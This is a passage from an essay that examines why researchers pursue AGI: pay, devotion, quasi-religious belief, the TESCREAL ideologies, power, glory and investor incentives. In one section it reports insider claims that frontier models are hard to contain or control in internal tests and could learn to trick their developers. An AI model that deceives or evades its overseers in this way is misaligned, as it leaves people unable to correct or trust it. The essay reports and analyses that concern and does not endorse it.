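Recruits' explanations are weak evidence of why they joined. Someone who joins Anthropic because they expect its shares to triple may instead cite its safety research, since that is more polite to the old employer and pleases the new one. A rival may believe this explanation, or may simply prefer copying a safety practice to losing another scientist. Competition for recruits could therefore spread safety practices even if most recruits came for the money.

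It also reflects fairly well on Amodei under Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism. If rivals copy a practice, Anthropic loses a hiring advantage, so someone who only wanted to beat them would keep quiet about what attracts good people. But his own account is the only evidence that the strategy changes rivals' behaviour. He also says it works better for the leading company, which gives him a reason to keep racing.

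### What scarce researchers can demand

Yudkowsky wanted his engineers to be able to walk out with the code. Today's researchers can't, but so few other people can do their jobs that threatening to leave may work nearly as well.

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who challenge their executives, often in public. The 2025 bidding for researchers gave them enormous pay and favourable vesting schedules for their shares. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best scientists. If that is right, companies retain these researchers partly by adopting policies they favour, which suggests that money alone isn't enough for them.

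Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also claim some credit for OpenAI backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company, although a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

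OpenAI replied that it has a lot of internal debate, but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. Curi also notes that executives have been responding to a political backlash against AI, so they might have moved towards regulation anyway. Dissent also has limits. The day before her article appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

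More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition to pace frontier AI development. Slower development could easily reduce the value of their shares, whereas signing the OpenAI letter of November 2023 helped staff protect a valuable share sale. The petition is therefore better evidence than the letter that signatories care about something other than the value of their shares. It is still not strong evidence, because one name among 1,000 attracts little attention and Anthropic's staff were agreeing with their own chief executive. Several of Coxon's colleagues took a bigger risk when they publicly endorsed his criticisms of Anthropic while still working there.

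Wealth probably helps people to speak out. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo had to risk most of his family's money for the right to criticise OpenAI, whereas a researcher with $50 million in the bank can afford to be sacked. But that researcher has more reason to be careful if they still have another $50 million to earn.

On November 24, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. She spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher told her that if companies keep making models smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say companies should stop training new models. Employees who know what a release would involve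 fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, and several think their executives no longer understand how serious the risks are.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the company had delayed some training to improve security, and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

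Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The positions they take could reveal more about their motives than interviews would. Someone who puts money first has a reason to want the models sold. Someone who mainly wants AGI to exist can accept keeping them inside the company, because the work continues. Someone who puts safety first and thinks even an unreleased model is dangerous should want the training to stop. The test is imperfect, since a company could still earn a lot from products made with a secret model, and an employee motivated by money might oppose a release for fear that a disaster would ruin the share price.

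The sources were anonymous, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree. But Anthropic had been a public company for five days, and its employees had a lot to lose from the news that its best models might never go on sale.

### Were the early researchers any purer?

A sceptic could say that money has only revealed what AGI researchers were always like. Nobody was offering them fortunes in the 2000s, and Yudkowsky himself thought that singularitarians would probably be more useful if they were rich. On this view, the early researchers seemed unworldly because they were poor, and they would have behaved like everyone else if they had received job offers like Meta's.

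Low pay kept out people who would not make even a small sacrifice, so the mix of people in the field changes as salaries rise. This is true even if none of the early researchers were especially selfless, and the sceptic is right that a small sacrifice proves only a little devotion.

If every early researcher would have given up AGI for a modest sum, most of those who later became rich should have stopped working or moved on to something more lucrative. But Legg made a fortune when Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and was still working there on AGI more than ten years later. A few famous people can't settle the question, though, and those who took the money and retired are much harder to find.

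Money can also change the motives of people already in the field. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in 2017, less than two years after joining OpenAI, that the prospect of getting rich had influenced them. Neither was a newcomer attracted by money, so better interviews would not have prevented this.

Even if a smaller share of the field is devoted to the mission, the number of devoted people can still have grown. If only a fifth of Anthropic's employees would put the mission ahead of getting rich, that would be about 1,000 people at one company, almost certainly more than were working on AGI in the whole world in 2005.

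## Do power, status or faith explain researchers' choices better?

A researcher who turns down money to work on AGI wants something else more, but her choice doesn't show what it is. She may be devoted to the good that AGI could do. Critics suggest instead that AGI is her religion, that she absorbed an ideology from the people around her, or that she wants the power and glory of having built it. Others think her motives hardly matter, because investors decide what the labs build.

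### "The rapture of the nerds"

People who mock the singularity call it "the rapture of the nerds", after the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful into heaven. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the comparison seriously. He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief and finds all of them in popular books about AI. His main examples are books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil.

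| Element | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies make people slow to learn, quick to forget and certain to die |
| A perfect new world | God founds a kingdom free of evil | Intelligent machines and human minds share a virtual world |
| New bodies to live in it | The saved receive angelic bodies | People copy their minds into machines and live forever as software |

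Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that the ancient writers and the AI authors both think the change is coming soon and that nothing can stop it. The ancient writers trusted God's plan, while Moravec and Kurzweil trust the evolution of technology. Both groups also expect the dead to return. Almost none of the AI authors believe in God, though Kurzweil calls the work a "spiritual quest".

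Faith would explain a good deal. Believers put up with poverty and ridicule for the sake of a transformed world, as several AGI researchers did in the 2000s. Members of the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to better reasoning, even came up with a version of hell in a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk. As Farrell (2025) retells it in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a future AI eternally torments everyone who knew it might exist and didn't do all they could to create it.

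Geraci has less evidence about working researchers. He concedes that most Western robotics research "does not and cannot depend upon" these promises. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's old university, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one of the books, but that doesn't show they believed what they read. He thought faith in the singularity was more common in AI than in robotics.

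The Extropians were already arguing about faith in December 1996, under the subject line "Singularity-worship". A member who signed as Twirlip asked how Yudkowsky could be so sure, since a rising curve might level off. Yudkowsky, then 17, answered that denying a singularity sounded like "pure faith", but admitted that his own statements had sounded like that too. He wrote that nobody could have known how much thinking about the design of minds lay behind a worshipful sentence like "The Powers will be ethical". He set out some of his reasoning, including a kind of mental leap he had invented in "maybe thirty seconds", said the rest was unpublished, and asked whether this was "now sufficiently atheist for you".

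Four years later another member, John Grigg, joked that believers in the singularity should be "Eliezerarians". "This is not a cult," Yudkowsky replied. He said he had no authority over any other singularitarian, and that people cared what he thought only because they were "walking in the same direction".

His 1996 answer took the right form, because a forecast should be judged by the evidence for it, not by what it resembles. Any prediction of a technology that could end disease and scarcity will sound like heaven, since people have always hoped for those things. The resemblance is still weak evidence against the prediction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of false predictions on this scale sound religious and 60% of true ones do. Someone who gave the singularity an even chance before noticing the resemblance should then be a little more cautious and give it 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8),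 or about 43%.

Sober-sounding forecasts can also be wrong. Geraci describes a 2008 special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, in which nearly all the contributors thought a computer equal to the human brain was centuries away at the earliest. That looks far too slow now that general-purpose AI systems match human experts in a number of fields. Ozy Brennan writes in Asterisk that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so.

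We should be able to tell faith from reasoned devotion by how people respond when the evidence turns against the comforting part of a belief. Yudkowsky gave up his confidence that superintelligence would be ethical, and with it his expectation of rescue, which someone who believed for comfort would have tried to keep. But his 1998 claim that almost no change in the odds would affect his dedication sounds very much like faith. A researcher today could write down what would persuade her that AGI is far off or not worth building. If it happened and she only changed her predicted date for AGI, Geraci's explanation of her motives would fit better than her own.

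Geraci's work also suggests a comparison between countries. He thinks Japan's religious traditions, in which objects can have a spirit, encourage people to welcome robots as partners in this world, not as a way out of it. If Christian ideas about the apocalypse make researchers want AGI, researchers from other traditions should want it less. But Liang Wenfeng spent a fortune on AGI in China and said he did it out of curiosity. One founder is weak evidence, though, and Chinese researchers have been reading American work on AI for years.

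### Seven ideologies and a family tree

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the drive to build AGI comes from a bundle of seven ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after the initials. Torres used to subscribe to the last of these, longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of a public discussion between them, Torres says the acronym began as a convenience. They kept writing about people such as Nick Bostrom, who had ties to nearly all seven movements, and listing the movements each time was tedious.

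| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome their biological limits |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, with help from free markets |
| Singularitarianism | AI that improves itself will soon transform the world |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about |
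| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | The far future matters more than nearly anything happening today |

Their 2024 paper makes a stronger claim than that these groups overlap. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute Gebru founded, states that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from "the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lays out the paper's history, which runs roughly as follows:

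1. Francis Galton coined "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving humanity by getting the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" fewer. California forcibly sterilised people under such a programme from 1909 to 1979.
2. In 1957 Julian Huxley, who soon became president of the British Eugenics Society, promoted "transhumanism", the idea that the whole species could transcend itself.
3. Genetic engineering and other new technologies later made it possible to imagine enhancement as a personal choice, without waiting generations for selective breeding. The Extropians organised around such hopes from 1988.
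4. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came out of that circle and helped to create the later movements. Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI and wanted "transhuman AGI".
5. Donors and investors close to these movements then paid for the companies. The effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put in $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year or so.

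The early links in this chain are weak evidence about researchers now. Somebody can share Huxley's hope that people will outgrow their limits without sharing his views on who should have children. Torres has catalogued racist and other discriminatory remarks by prominent members of these movements. These are more relevant than ancestry, but they are evidence about the people who made them, not about an engineer at OpenAI. The strongest link is funding. Gebru recalls that more than ten years earlier she could avoid people who thought like this, but by the time of the discussion they were at the forefront of the funding.

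Brennan objects that the TESCREAL label groups together people who oppose each other, such as Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. Torres answers that the two sides want much the same future and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Brennan partly agrees, comparing them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech. But an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Brennan thinks Torres too often assumes that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) refers to "distinct but overlapping communities", a description that is easier to defend.

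Many researchers hold none of these views. Globaia concedes that plenty of people working on AGI have never heard of these ideologies, and limits its claim to those who set the field's goals and "write its cheques". A simpler version of the theory might apply to more researchers. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes a belief that technological change is inevitable, good, and better than any other way of solving problems. An engineer can easily hold this belief without knowing what cosmism is.

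In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker groups most of the same movements together as "the ideology of technological salvation". According to Kirkus Reviews, he blames groupthink in the technology industry and says many venture capitalists and executives hold this worldview. He thinks people are drawn to it as an escape from limits. Kritik Bakış's *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* quotes him as writing, "These ideas offer transcendence." He reasons that a person who expects to live in space can ignore the scarcity of resources on Earth.

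Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* summarises his technical argument that chatbots will keep inventing facts until some AI truly understands words, and that training on ever more data may make models worse. Progress in 2026 has weakened that argument considerably, but his political argument doesn't depend on it. Global warming, inequality and the risk of nuclear war are partly conflicts between people, and a very capable machine might not settle them.

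People can sincerely believe ideas they picked up from their friends, so ideology and sincerity aren't strictly rival explanations. Gebru, Torres and Becker dispute that researchers reached their conclusions by weighing the evidence. One way to test this is to see what researchers do when their friends change their minds. Yudkowsky's circle turned against building AGI, but some people who had learned from that circle to worry about AI went on building AGI at Anthropic. They may have had good reasons of their own, or they may have been influenced by new colleagues and better pay.

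### Wanting to be the one who builds it

*Empire of AI* (2025), journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI based on hundreds of interviews, compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires. She argues that they take other people's data and other resources, depend on low-paid labour in poorer countries, and employ so many researchers that they shape what everyone else can learn about AI. She also writes about the Kenyan workers who labelled descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI's filters. According to Globaia, some of them earned as little as $1.32 an hour.

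Hao compares OpenAI's pursuit of AGI to the civilising mission of empires. She allows that it may have begun as sincere idealism, but thinks it has become a formula for gathering power. She argues that the mission attracts talented people, gives the company a reason to brush aside regulation and dissent, and is vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret when they need to.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar view. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists nine things that people pursuing superintelligence hope to get from it, from cures for disease to mind uploading, and adds power as a tenth. He thinks everyone in the race assumes that intelligence brings power and that they would be the best people to hold it. The founders' disputes support him, since the founders fought at least as hard over control as over shares.

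Glory is a more realistic hope than power for an ordinary researcher at a company of 5,000 people. Only one team will build AGI first, and a person can badly want to be on it without caring much about money or what AGI does afterwards. This motive would explain why people who call AGI inevitable still rush to work on it. If AGI is coming anyway, who gets the credit is one of the few things still undecided.

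Devotion can also lead people to seek control. A founder who thinks AGI is dangerous and distrusts his rivals will want to control it himself rather than leave it to them. Ambition also doesn't necessarily spoil the work. James Watson and Francis Crick very much wanted to be first to find the structure of DNA, and the structure they proposed was correct.

A lab could test whether a researcher is motivated by glory or devotion by offering her a job that would do more for AGI than her present one, on condition that nobody ever learned she had done it. If she only wants AGI to go well, she should accept. Jacob Coxon reports that Anthropic's staff readily switched to duller, lower-status work. This is a little evidence of devotion, though their colleagues knew about the switch and presumably thought well of them for it.

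Founders need a different test, because they already have the credit. One is whether they would support an outside body with the authority to stop them. Supporting a general limit on the speed of development isn't enough, since such a limit may help the leading company stay ahead. A founder would be much harder to accuse of wanting power if he supported a limit that would make his own company lose its lead.

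### What the investors are buying

Aguirre thinks researchers' motives mattered more in the past. Until about 2020, he writes, curiosity drove most AI research, and when asked what it was for, people would vaguely mention new medicines or materials. Then some of the world's largest companies turned it into an engineering and product business. He writes that researchers, "while relevant, are no longer in charge of the process".

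Aguirre says these companies want AGI, when better tools would also sell, because AGI can replace workers one for one. An employer who would never pay thousands of dollars a year for a tool that makes an employee more productive, he argues, will pay that much to do without the employee. He says people in the industry are quite open about this in private, and he cites the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter as support.

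Aguirre puts the world economy at about $100 trillion a year. As a rough calculation, suppose half of that goes to workers, and AI takes over a tenth of their work at half the price. The companies selling the AI would collect $2.5 trillion a year. If instead a billion people each paid $20 a month for an AI assistant, the companies would collect $240 billion a year, less than a tenth as much.

On this account, a lab would still build AGI if every singularitarian on its staff were replaced by someone who worked there for the salary. That would explain why large companies with no singularitarian tradition began pursuing AGI once the technology started to work. It would also explain why people still talk about a mission, since such talk helps to raise money whether or not they believe it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes how companies and investors present building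 AGI as an ethical obligation and argue that a better future justifies sacrifices today.

Investors arrived late. Nobody was going to earn trillions from AGI in 2002, when the Singularity Institute was struggling to pay Yudkowsky. Believers kept the idea going, and some later persuaded rich people to fund it. Farrell thinks the early breakthroughs might never have happened without the believers' strange visions of the future. Because researchers are so scarce, they also still have some leverage over their employers, which OpenAI's staff have used to influence the company's politics.

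If AGI stopped looking profitable, it would soon be clear whether the market or devotion better explains researchers' choices. For example, if a tax on AI labour equalled the wages it replaced, investors would move their money elsewhere. Anyone still working on AGI for an academic salary would be doing it for a reason other than money, as people were in the 2000s.

Aguirre's own proposal offers a gentler test of researchers' motives. He wants companies to build "Tool AI", powerful systems that don't combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he thinks these could bring most of the benefits people expect from AGI. A researcher who mainly wants to cure cancer should be happy to work on such tools if she agrees with him about what they can do. An investor who wants to capture the money now paid in wages should be less satisfied with them, as should a researcher who wants AGI for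 its own sake or for the glory.

### How a sincere person comes to believe what pays

Most researchers probably have several of these motives at once and couldn't say how much each one matters. Greg Brockman wrote about both the mission and the billion dollars in his journal. A person with mixed motives doesn't have to lie, because money can influence what she believes.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether her lab does more good than harm, and each side has six equally good arguments. She likes her job, so she examines the six arguments against the lab carefully and finds flaws in three. She reads the six in favour more quickly and finds a flaw in one. That leaves five arguments for staying and three for leaving, so she stays. Every flaw she found was real, but she would have reached a different answer if she had owned shares in a company that stood to gain from a pause. Imagining that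 she owns those shares is one of the few checks she can make on herself.

A whole lab can become too optimistic even if nobody in it reasons like this. Suppose its staff fall into five equal groups, whose honest estimates of the chance that AGI causes a disaster are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The average is about 15%. If everyone whose estimate is above 15% resigns, the average among those who remain is about 6%. They will feel reassured because their colleagues mostly agree with them. Some people with high estimates, such as Dario Amodei, do stay, but they usually justify staying by the further belief that the danger would be greater without them.

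Farrell, writing in June 2025, thought that most people in this community were no more hypocritical than anyone else. He found it natural that founders struggle to understand criticism when their next funding round depends on not understanding it, but said ordinary engineers face fewer such temptations. That distinction was fair at the time, but it is less so now that ordinary engineers at Anthropic have also become rich on paper.

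The same suspicion applies to critics. Someone who warns about AI for a living or writes books against it would also find it awkward to change their mind. Anybody with a salary can easily be accused of bias, but the accusation doesn't show whether their beliefs are true. If a researcher's shares make her too confident that AGI will be safe, the remedy is to examine the evidence for its safety more closely.

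Her sincerity doesn't provide that evidence. Whether AGI benefits people depends on whether anyone can control it, who owns it, and what happens to those whose work it takes. The feelings of the person who trained it don't change any of this. Farrell mentions the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work hard and build up the capital behind the modern economy. They meant to serve God, and the economy they helped create was a by-product that affected people who had never shared their faith, in good ways and bad.

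Sincerity can even make a researcher more dangerous. A researcher who only wants to be rich has a strong reason to stop if AGI seems likely to kill her. Yudkowsky clearly wasn't motivated by money, and in the same 1996 message where he answered the charge of worship, he wrote that if human lives turned out to have no objective meaning, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the machines "ground up" everyone for spare atoms.
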